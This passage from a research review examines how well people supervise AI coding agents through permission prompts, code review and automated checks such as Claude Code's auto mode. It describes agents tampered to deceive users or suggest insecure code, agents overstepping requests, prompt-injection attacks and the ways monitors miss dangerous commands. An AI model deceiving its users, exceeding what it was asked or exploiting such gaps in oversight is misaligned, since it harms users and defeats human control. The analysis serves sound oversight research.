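### How much carries over to supervising an agent

At least half the programs in both malware experiments were malicious, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. If only 5 of an agent's 1,000 actions were dangerous, a supervisor who performed like the experts in the game would stop about four of those and about 250 safe ones. Few users would put up with so many false alarms, so the supervisor would have to demand more evidence before stopping an action.

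With a d' of 1.67, experts who cut their false-alarm rate to 10% would catch about 65% of the dangerous actions, and at 1% they would catch about 26%. Novices, with a d' of 0.83, would catch about 32% and 7%. Expertise would still make a large difference, but at the lower false-alarm rate even experts would miss most of the dangerous actions. These estimates assume that sensitivity doesn't fall when danger is rare, which evidence from radiology and airport screening puts in doubt.

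A supervisor would usually have less information, too. Aonzo and colleagues made sure every report contained enough information for a correct verdict, but they note that real reports are often incomplete. A permission prompt may show little more than a command. Listing the files the command would change and the servers it would contact might help inexperienced supervisors most, as the tool in the laptop study seems to have done.

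The participants also knew that they were looking for malware. Lit and colleagues acknowledge that this primed them, much as the instruction to look for security issues primed the code reviewers. They also acknowledge that it is unclear whether people look for the same clues when they install software in ordinary life. Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018), in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, followed 50 home users for four months on monitored laptops and found that computer expertise was significantly related to malware attacks. But attacks depend on what people download and which sites they visit as well as on how well they judge a program, so these field data don't settle the question.

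A company could recreate some of the experiments' favourable conditions by having an automated check send a few suspicious actions to a security expert. The expert would know that each action might be dangerous and could spend several minutes on it, and a larger share of the actions would be dangerous than if the expert reviewed them all. The experiments are a better guide to that job than to answering every permission prompt, though the expert could only catch dangerous actions that the automated check had passed on.

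## Developers accepting code from an AI assistant

A developer who accepts code from an AI assistant is partly the code's author and partly its reviewer. Unlike the participants in the malware experiments, the developer usually has no reason to expect an attack and wants the code to work so they can move on to the next task. People who supervise agents are in much the same position. Studies of such developers differ on the value of experience, partly because they measure different skills.

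### Experience and the security of finished code

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 freelance developers to build a small web application where users could register, log in and keep a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security. They scored the 138 working applications, giving one point for storing passwords safely and one for each of four common vulnerabilities the application avoided.

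| Share of applications with the problem | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Users can plant code that runs in other visitors' browsers | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Other websites can send requests in a logged-in user's name | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Unchecked input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Average score, of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

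More experienced programmers scored significantly higher, but the paper reports two different sizes for the effect. According to the text, one standard deviation of experience, about five years, multiplied the odds of earning each point by 1.43. The results table gives 1.23, with a 95% interval from 1.05 to 1.45. The smaller figure fits better with the reported correlation of 0.2 between experience and score. At that size, five more years of programming corresponded to about a quarter of a point more out of five.

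The three groups did not differ significantly, but Gemini may still have made a difference. Developers with the paid version averaged 0.45 points more than those without AI, a larger difference than five years of experience seems to make, and the comparison narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065). Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace programming experience, but their data don't settle this, and Google has since released much stronger models.

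Security experience did not help. Developers with security experience averaged 1.95 points and those without it averaged 2.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without AI, the two groups scored almost the same (1.81 and 1.80). With paid Gemini, developers without security experience did better, at 2.68 against 2.00. Jost and colleagues suggest that people with a security background may have been overconfident. However, a single course counted as security experience, and only ten of the 159 developers had worked at a security company, so the result is weak evidence about specialists.

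Experience may help developers write working code more than it helps them write secure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without AI. The harder task was to connect an application to a user's Gmail account. More experienced programmers were more likely to get it working, as were people who had used the same software interface before. But nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot, even though the researchers had said they would evaluate security. Few developers realised this, and they disagreed that they had solved the task securely in only 11 of 88 ratings.

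### An assistant trained to suggest insecure code

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether developers notice bad suggestions, which finished code doesn't show. The study had 30 professional developers with an average of ten years' programming experience, and twelve worked mainly in security. The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, query a database and look up a website's internet address.

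Ten developers used an assistant that wrote blocks of code from a description in English, ten used one that completed code as they typed, and ten worked without an assistant. The researchers had tampered with both assistants to make them suggest insecure code for the study's tasks, and did not tell the developers. Each developer had four chances to introduce a vulnerability, so each group had 40. The table shows how often the assistant's insecure code ended up in the developers' work.

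| | Assistant that wrote blocks | Assistant that completed code |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | 33 of 40 (83%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Security specialists | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Other developers | 22 of 24 (92%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |

Acceptance of individual vulnerabilities ranged from 70% to 90% with the first assistant and from 30% to 40% with the second. Most people using the second assistant started from code they had found on websites, and it suggested nothing when they pasted in a complete example, so the lower rates don't mean that they were more vigilant. Some vulnerabilities also appeared without tampering, as nine of the ten developers without an assistant left their database query open to SQL injection.

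Security specialists did better than other developers with one assistant and worse with the other. With only four specialists in each group, either difference could be due to chance. When interviewed, most specialists already knew about the security issues in the tasks but said they had focused on making the program work in the time they had. One first chose a secure form of encryption but accepted the assistant's weaker replacement while fixing an unrelated error.

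Oh and colleagues found no significant correlation between years of programming and accepting the insecure code. But only 20 people used a tampered assistant, and in a group of that size a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. An effect as small as the one Jost and colleagues found would almost certainly have gone undetected, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Some developers resisted the suggestions without recognising the danger. One specialist rejected most of the assistant's code because he doubted it would work, and said he would happily have used it if he had known the tool was reliable. He had a stricter criterion for accepting code, not greater sensitivity to danger. However, Oh and colleagues could not measure false alarms, where developers reject safe code, because they had no group with an untampered assistant.

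These acceptance rates are dated because the assistants ran on a small model and suggested short pieces of code, whereas current agents can write whole features and test them. Developers may still accept code because it works, which matters more as AI writes a growing share of code. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, gave freelancers an assistant that recommended protecting passwords with the outdated MD5. Of the developers they warned about insecure AI recommendations, 32% still accepted weak suggestions, often with confidence. The warning gave those developers a reason to look for a problem, so inattention alone is unlikely to explain their mistake.

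### Choosing to check

Other developers can write secure code but don't until someone asks. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked 80 freelancers, with an average of nine years' experience, to write the part of a website that registers users and stores their passwords. The researchers randomly gave each freelancer one of four instructions, then reminded anyone who stored passwords as readable text to make them secure.

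| Instruction | Average first score, of 7 | Average final score, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store the passwords securely | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Of the 20 developers who were not told to store passwords securely, 15 first stored them as readable text. After the reminder, 12 of those 15 scored 5 or 6 out of 7. They had known how to store passwords securely, or had been able to find out, but had not tried. People are also poor judges of what they would do unprompted. Of the 40 developers told to store passwords securely, 31 said they would have done so anyway, but only four of the 20 without the instruction did so at first.

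Many of the developers in that experiment did not use AI, so it is about taking care in general. In a companion study, Yardim and colleagues watched 21 computer science students at work. Eleven of them said it was important to check an AI assistant's answers, but only two checked every piece of code before using it.

Mousavi and colleagues found that only two of the 44 professionals in the Copilot study deliberately raised security with it, and both rated their own security knowledge highly. One asked Copilot to check its work, and it fixed code that would have accepted a connection to an impostor's server. The other received useful advice but did not act on it.

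A fixed routine could make this choice for people. Mousavi and colleagues added a request to 38 of the saved conversations, asking Copilot to review the code and improve it according to good security practice. Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 cases in which the code might use an outdated security protocol. It corrected only 42% of the cases in which the code didn't check that it had reached the right server, and it overlooked several flaws in the harder task. Newer models would probably find more. But this kind of review is limited to flaws the AI can recognise, and an assistant that has been tampered with might approve its own insecure code.

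### A flaw that more senior developers missed

*From Preventive to Reactive* interviewed 15 software engineers, then observed 14 of them using Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal. None of the 14 asked for security in their first request, though many had just described security risks in the interview. Only two caught security problems that the task had not mentioned.

One of them, a developer with about a year and a half of professional experience, had asked the agent to build a feature for updating a user's profile. The code worked, but it used a number in the request, rather than the logged-in user's identity, to determine which profile to change. Anyone could therefore edit someone else's profile by entering that person's number. She noticed immediately that the code didn't check whether the user had permission.

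The other was a developer with three years' experience who was repairing a file-upload function. Once it worked, he asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a kind of attack that he admitted he had not thought of. He chose to ask, but unlike her, he relied on the AI to recognise the problem.

The paper says that more senior participants missed the flaw in the profile feature, but only six people attempted that task. Three of them had four or five years' experience, and the other two who missed the flaw had one year each. So at most three of the developers who missed it were more senior, and none of them was very senior.

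The case shows that a developer can catch such a flaw without long experience, and that four or five years of experience don't guarantee a catch. It can't show that experience makes no difference. Suppose each of the three more experienced developers had a 40% chance of catching the flaw, and each of the three less experienced ones had a 20% chance. If only one developer caught it, that developer would be from the less experienced group about 27% of the time. The participants also chose their own tasks and had just talked about security, which might have made them more alert. But nothing was at stake, and one developer said he would not have been satisfied with the same code in his job.

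### How the findings fit together

Writing secure code, noticing a bad suggestion and choosing to check are different skills, and years of programming may help most with writing. Someone who has written hundreds of database queries may use a safe form out of habit, without thinking about attacks. When an assistant supplies a finished query, the developer may never use that habit. The developer has to know the particular danger, and stop to check, to notice that something is missing from code that works.

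This would explain why experience predicted more secure applications in the study by Jost and colleagues but did not predict who found vulnerabilities in the earlier experiments on human-written code. It would also explain how a junior developer who knew about permissions could catch what others missed.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Jost and colleagues scored only finished applications, about two thirds of which came from people using Gemini. They estimated a single effect of experience for everyone, so they can't tell whether more experienced developers wrote better code themselves or rejected more of Gemini's mistakes. Eleven of the Gemini users said their knowledge or experience helped them judge its suggestions. A better test would have the same developers write some code themselves and then judge safe and flawed code from an assistant, with only half of the developers told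 to look for problems.

Until someone runs such a test, a company shouldn't assume that its best programmers will also be best at supervising agents. A record of writing secure software is evidence of only one of these skills, and measuring the others takes both announced and planted tests, as it does with code reviewers.

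## Permission prompts in Claude Code: a trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test that planted dangerous commands in permission prompts to measure how often people refuse them. It compares people with auto mode, in which a second AI model reads the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, then allows or blocks the action.

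A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The margin of sampling error for each figure is about two percentage points either way.

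The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. Tiredness can't explain most of the misses, because even early in a session testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

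### What a person adds to the check

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers can be found by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 (5.2%) of the 116 commands that the check missed. Adding the average tester to the check would therefore have raised the total caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%).

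Multiplying the two miss rates overestimates how much people add to the check, because it assumes that the two make mistakes independently. On that assumption, people would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 16, for a combined catch rate of 90.5%. That is about 2.6 times as many as they actually caught. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. The most likely reason is that some commands look harmless, so both people and the check tend to miss them.

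The 5.2% is uncertain because it is based on six catches. Treating the 116 misses as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%. The uncertainty could be larger, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and a few of them might account for most of the misses.

Even so, reading every prompt seems a slow way to improve on the check. If 5 in 1,000 actions are dangerous, as in the earlier example, the average tester would stop one more dangerous action than the check would for about every 35,000 actions reviewed. At ten seconds per action, reviewing that many takes about 97 hours.

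### Players who knew what to look for

People caught far more in a browser game that a developer built to test them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. Players had 60 seconds to approve or deny commands from an imaginary coding agent. They knew some commands would be dangerous, and about 34% were.

Average accuracy was 66.3%, which the game's developer describes as missing one threat in three. The miss rates for each type of threat also suggest that players caught about two thirds of them. If the figure instead covered all decisions, it would be a poor result, because someone who approved everything would score about the same.

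| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Planting a task that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Installing a package with a deceptively similar name | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project | Reading a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", approving it 64.7% of the time. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and the log just above the prompt showed the script's text. Players missed three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent out data or ran unknown code. Reading the prompt carefully is not enough when the harmful code is in a file that the prompt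 only names.

Players also blocked many safe commands. For example, they refused to let the agent clear out a folder of generated files 45% of the time. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of sessions, but in only 20.8% of all sessions did they also block no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A session averaged about ten commands, three or four of them threats, so some players probably caught every threat by luck.

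### Why the catch rates differ so much

The players knew what to look for and had nothing else to do, while the testers were trying to complete coding work. This difference alone could account for much of the gap, since telling the code reviewers described earlier to look for security issues raised the catch rate from 12% to 54%.

The share of dangerous commands a supervisor catches also depends on how common they are. Suppose a supervisor has a d' of 1.5 and sets the threshold that minimizes total mistakes, counting misses and false alarms equally. If 34% of commands are dangerous, the supervisor catches 62% of them. If 2% are dangerous, the supervisor catches only 3%. The same person could therefore look vigilant in the game and negligent at work without any change in ability. Real supervisors should be more suspicious than this, because a missed dangerous command usually does much more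 harm than a false alarm.

The players also chose to play a game about spotting dangerous commands, and some came from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They probably knew and cared more about the subject than a typical developer. The results count each play separately, so someone who played ten times to improve their score counts ten times. On the other hand, the 60-second limit probably made players miss threats they would have caught with more time.

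The post doesn't give a false-alarm rate for Anthropic's testers, which would help to show whether they couldn't recognise the dangerous commands or just weren't suspicious enough to stop them. If they wrongly refused 3% of safe commands, their d' was about 0.8, close to that of the novices in the malware game. If they refused only 0.1%, it was about 2.0, higher than that of the malware experts. Getting the testers to demand less evidence before refusing a command would help a great deal if their d' was 2.0, but would mostly produce false alarms if it was 0.8.

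### Experiments that measured false alarms

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people who did not work in software. Thirty-four of them approved or denied each of 18 actions that a simulated assistant proposed over a day of errands and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. These participants blocked those seven actions 59.6% of the time, and blocked actions the task required about 6% of the time.

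These results don't show that people outside software supervise agents four times as well as paid testers, because participants had no other work to do, the prompts described each action in plain language, and 39% of the actions were out of bounds. Not all seven out-of-bounds actions were dangerous, either. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed.

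What the prompt shows also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a report from the raw invoices, then asks to send it to the auditor. If the prompt shows only that last step, the request looks fine because nothing in it reveals that the report was built from the raw invoices.

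Each group of 20 volunteers saw a different kind of prompt. The table derives d' and c from the published approval counts.

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
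| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

Volunteers who saw more information were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and also more inclined to refuse. The groups are small, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The most effective prompt took about 17 seconds longer to answer than the short description, which would add 28 minutes to a day with 100 prompts. People who face that many prompts might stop reading them.

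### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial is consistent with it, and a similar pattern appears in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code changes. As reviewers gained experience with these changes, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The agents' changes did not get smaller, and approval of changes written by people fell over the same period.

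Those reviewers may have approved more because they had learned, correctly, that the agents' work was good. The study's approval rates alone can't show whether that was the reason. The right answer to a planted test is known, so the fall in the trial is more worrying than a rise in approvals.

Asking a supervisor about more actions can make supervision less safe if their attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks a person about five actions with one that asks about hundreds, where the person is clicking "approve" by reflex by the time a malicious action arrives. The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of when asking about fewer actions is safer. A tired supervisor who sees every action catches 5% of the dangerous ones. A fresh supervisor who sees only a few selected actions might catch 17% of the dangerous ones among them. The selective system therefore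 catches more if it shows the supervisor at least 30% of all dangerous actions, even if it blocks none itself. This assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline in the catch rate.

But fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but these people blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who were asked about every action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since they answered fewer prompts than the others and the study took about 11 minutes on average. Setting rules may have made them feel protected.

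*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, so this doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it does suggest that knowing about the danger is not enough to keep people reading the prompts closely.

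### What users approve in ordinary work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% the company reported in March 2026. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex.

The approval rate on its own is weak evidence of that. If 5 in 1,000 actions are dangerous, a supervisor who refuses all of those and nothing else approves 99.5%. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, for instance because they would have designed a feature differently. The 39% shows that users read plans and are willing to reject them, but it is weak evidence that they would spot a dangerous step.

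Users' settings are clearer evidence that prompts annoy people. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had created a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of them allowed either any command or any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve because they are tired of being asked. If someone clicks "don't ask again" out of impatience, that approval becomes a lasting rule. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that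 didn't make the effect clear; some cases involved both. Because the analysis covers only reported cases, it doesn't show how risky either habit is.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. People who follow that advice would do their riskiest work in manual mode, which could produce this gap even if both methods were equally safe.

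### How good the automated check is

Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated check, commissioned the trial, and published the results. That is a reason to look at how the check does on cases harder than a clearly dangerous command.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

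A person has an advantage over the check because users know what they meant. Employees had evidently caught some of those 52 cases, which came from sessions in which they had refused the action. The testers in the trial had much less opportunity to use this knowledge, because they were working on someone else's task in an environment they had no reason to protect. An attentive owner of a live system might catch more than 5.2% of what the check misses. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

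Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the check on these ambiguous cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They ran 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in settings where similar-looking jobs were off limits. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. The check let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones, partly because it doesn't review edits to files inside the project folder. It missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that it did review, and it blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

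Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because they designed the tasks to be as confusing as possible. Their results show that the 89% depends heavily on the commands in the trial, but not that a supervisor would have done better, since they tested an early version of auto mode and no one had people review the same actions. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) also includes auto mode in a comparison, but runs the check on another company's model, so it doesn't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use.

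Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to attack agents running in auto mode through instructions hidden in material the agents read, and none succeeded. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the check, so the models' own resistance accounts for most of this result.

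Critics have mostly accepted that people do badly at permission prompts, but have questioned how far to trust auto mode as a replacement. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's post, agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% of commands that the check allowed and asks for more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a malicious tool to download files before running the tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. The developer of the browser game, in an update to scalex.dev, also welcomes the new default but wants better sandboxes and narrower permissions. Both argue for containment, which would limit the damage from the 110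 commands that neither the person nor the check stopped.

### The missing breakdown by expertise

The participants are described as professional testers in Anthropic's post and as paid developers in a chart caption that Willison reproduces. In the post, Anthropic doesn't report how many knew about security, how long they had programmed or how well they knew Claude Code, and it doesn't compare catch rates by any of these.

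The average catch rate of 13.6% could hide large differences between testers. If a tenth of them were specialists who caught 60% of dangerous commands, the others would have caught only about 8%. Or every tester may have had the same chance, about one in seven, of catching one. The totals fit both possibilities because each person saw only one dangerous command. Telling them apart would require recording each tester's background or giving each tester several dangerous commands, along with safe ones to measure false alarms.

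## Technical professionals and general users facing a deceptive agent

Anthropic's trial leaves open whether expertise helped anyone catch the dangerous command. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared technical professionals with other people and reports an "expert's paradox", in which the professionals were worse at noticing that an agent was deceiving them. The study's data don't establish this effect, which, if real, might mean that companies are choosing the wrong people to supervise agents.

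### Three tasks with tampered agents

Li and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person did three of nine tasks with an AI agent, in about 40 minutes. Some tasks were everyday ones, such as choosing a taxi service or answering email, and others came from professional work, such as picking a job candidate, writing a medical report or finding a software package. Participants mostly had to judge a finished piece of work or a recommendation, rather than a single command as in a permission prompt.

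The researchers had tampered with every agent. One overstated a taxi company's fare by $10 so that its competitor looked cheaper. Another put private health information into a flight booking, and a third recommended a malicious package.

Participants saw one of three warnings. The weakest was a disclaimer at the start, and only 24% of the people who got it said they noticed it. A stronger one was a small reminder beside every answer. The strongest was an alert that appeared when the agent produced something suspicious and stopped the participant's work until they acknowledged it.

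Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. They then checked whether those participants could correctly describe the problem.

| Noticed something odd | Opening disclaimer | Constant reminder | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6% (47 of 549) | 20.0% (36 of 180) | 25.0% (45 of 180) |
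| Technical professionals | 6.8% (14 of 207) | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 22.2% (14 of 63) |
| General users | 9.6% (33 of 342) | 21.5% (20 of 93) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes, and they fit only if each person's three answers are counted separately. The 8.6% is therefore a share of answers, although Li and colleagues describe it as a share of participants. Between 9% and 26% of the people who got only the disclaimer noticed at least one problem. Across all three warnings, 85 of the 303 people (28%) did.

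Fewer identified the problem correctly, at 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. The paper sometimes presents these figures as rates of noticing, which makes them easy to confuse with the 8.6% and 25.0%.

### Testing the expert's paradox

Li and colleagues report no statistical test of the gap between professionals and general users, but their published counts are enough to run one. Professionals gave 44 of the 128 answers that reported something odd. They would have given about 51 if the two groups had been equally likely to notice problems under each warning. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the groups within each warning level and then combines the results, gives p = 0.17, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

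Even that overstates the evidence, because the test treats all 909 answers as independent. If they were, about 107 people would have noticed at least one problem, but only 85 did, so some people tended to notice problems repeatedly. In the extreme case where each person gave the same answer in all three tasks, p would be about 0.43.

Professionals did worse than general users under all three warnings, but this could be chance. If the two groups did not really differ, one or the other would still do worse in all three comparisons a quarter of the time.

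Professionals' odds of noticing a problem were an estimated 0.75 times those of general users, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 1.13. The interval would be wider if it allowed for repeated answers from the same person. Professionals may therefore have been worse than general users, equally good or slightly better. The data still count against the large advantage that many companies would expect technical staff to have.

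The gap looks most dramatic in the two coding tasks. None of the professionals and 8.1% of general users noticed a problem with the malicious package. When the agent misjudged a candidate's code, 9.1% of professionals and 13.5% of general users noticed something. The paper gives no counts for these tasks, but the percentages would fit 0 of 22 professionals and 3 of 37 general users in the first task, and 2 of 22 and 5 of 37 in the second. With counts this small, these differences could easily be due to chance.

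A lower rate of noticing wouldn't necessarily mean less skill, either. Every agent had been tampered with, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. If the general users were more willing to answer "unsure", they would look more observant without being better at telling a deceptive agent from an honest one. Comparing how often each group correctly identified the problem would help, but Li and colleagues don't report this.

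### Who counted as a professional

The professionals were the 119 participants with IT or technical jobs. Li and colleagues did not measure security skill, so the group could have included both people who investigate attacks and people who have never thought about them. The 24 participants who worked in healthcare counted as general users, even though one task was to write a medical report. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the paradox might not hold for experts in medicine or other fields.

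It is also unclear who did which tasks. The paper describes assigning sets of tasks at random, but also says that the coding and medical tasks went to people with relevant backgrounds. If the coding tasks did go to people with coding backgrounds, some of the "general users" who did them may have had years of programming experience. The study compares job categories and assumes that they reflect competence.

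Li and colleagues suggest that professionals use their knowledge to judge the quality of an agent's work and assume that it was produced honestly. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people who accepted an agent's wrong answer often justified it by citing the agent's "reasonable" process. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people supervising an agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Supervision helped avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed people's attention. These findings make the explanation plausible for supervisors in general, but they don't show that technical knowledge makes the problem worse.

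### What separated the people who noticed

Li and colleagues also compared rates of noticing by participants' traits and attitudes. The counts again follow from the percentages.

| Trait | When participants reported it | Noticed, first group | Noticed, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent's work: low / moderate or high | After the task | 23.19% (16 of 69) | 7.02% (59 of 840) |
| Work matched expectations: little / moderately or well | After the task | 24.29% (17 of 70) | 6.91% (58 of 839) |
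| Education: up to bachelor's / master's or PhD | Before | 10.68% (58 of 543) | 4.64% (17 of 366) |
| Known problems with AI: yes or unsure / no | Before | 9.52% (62 of 651) | 5.04% (13 of 258) |
| Confidence in spotting AI problems: lower / higher | Before | 8.89% (20 of 225) | 8.04% (55 of 684) |

These figures imply 75 answers in which someone noticed a problem, but the results by warning level imply 128. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have left out the "unsure" answers here.

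The two largest differences involve low trust and seeing that the agent's work did not match expectations. Li and colleagues treat both as causes of noticing something odd, and as signs of a "security mindset" that protects people. But participants rated trust and consistency after the task, on the same form that asked whether they had noticed anything odd. Someone who found a strange spelling in a cover letter would naturally report trusting the letter less and finding it less consistent with their expectations.

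Participants had low trust in the agent's work in 16 (21%) of the 75 answers where they reported a problem, compared with 53 (6%) of the other 834. We would expect this difference if noticing a problem lowers trust, even if trust has no effect on noticing. More surprisingly, in the other 59 answers where they reported a problem, participants still trusted the agent's work at least moderately.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers distort their estimates when they control for something the experiment itself could have changed. Asking participants questions before the experiment avoids this problem but can suggest ideas to them, a trade-off that Blackwell and co-authors also discuss. Li and colleagues asked people before the tasks how well they could spot AI problems, which might have made some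 of them more watchful.

The trust participants reported beforehand is better evidence, but the paper's two analyses of it disagree. In the analysis by answer, people with lower and higher initial trust noticed something about equally often (8.21% and 8.33%). In the analysis by person, those who noticed something had started with slightly lower trust (3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.96). The paper gives the p-value for that difference as 0.021 in the text and 0.007 in the table.

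The evidence for a "security mindset" also includes what participants said they had relied on. When they said they had relied on their own judgment, they noticed a problem in 19.6% of cases, and the published totals imply a rate of about 11% for the rest. But this question was also on the after-task form, and participants could rely on their own judgment of a letter's tone without thinking about security.

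Li and colleagues see the lower rate of noticing among people with higher degrees as further support for the expert's paradox. Noticing the deception can't have affected a person's education, but a master's degree in any subject is a poor measure of expertise in supervising agents. People aged 35 or over also noticed less often than younger people (5.49% against 9.43%), so people with higher degrees may have noticed less often because they were older. The comparison does not separate the effects of age and education. It also treats each person's three answers as independent. If those answers had always agreed, the difference by education would fall just short of significance, at about p = 0.06.

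### Confidence as a guide to ability

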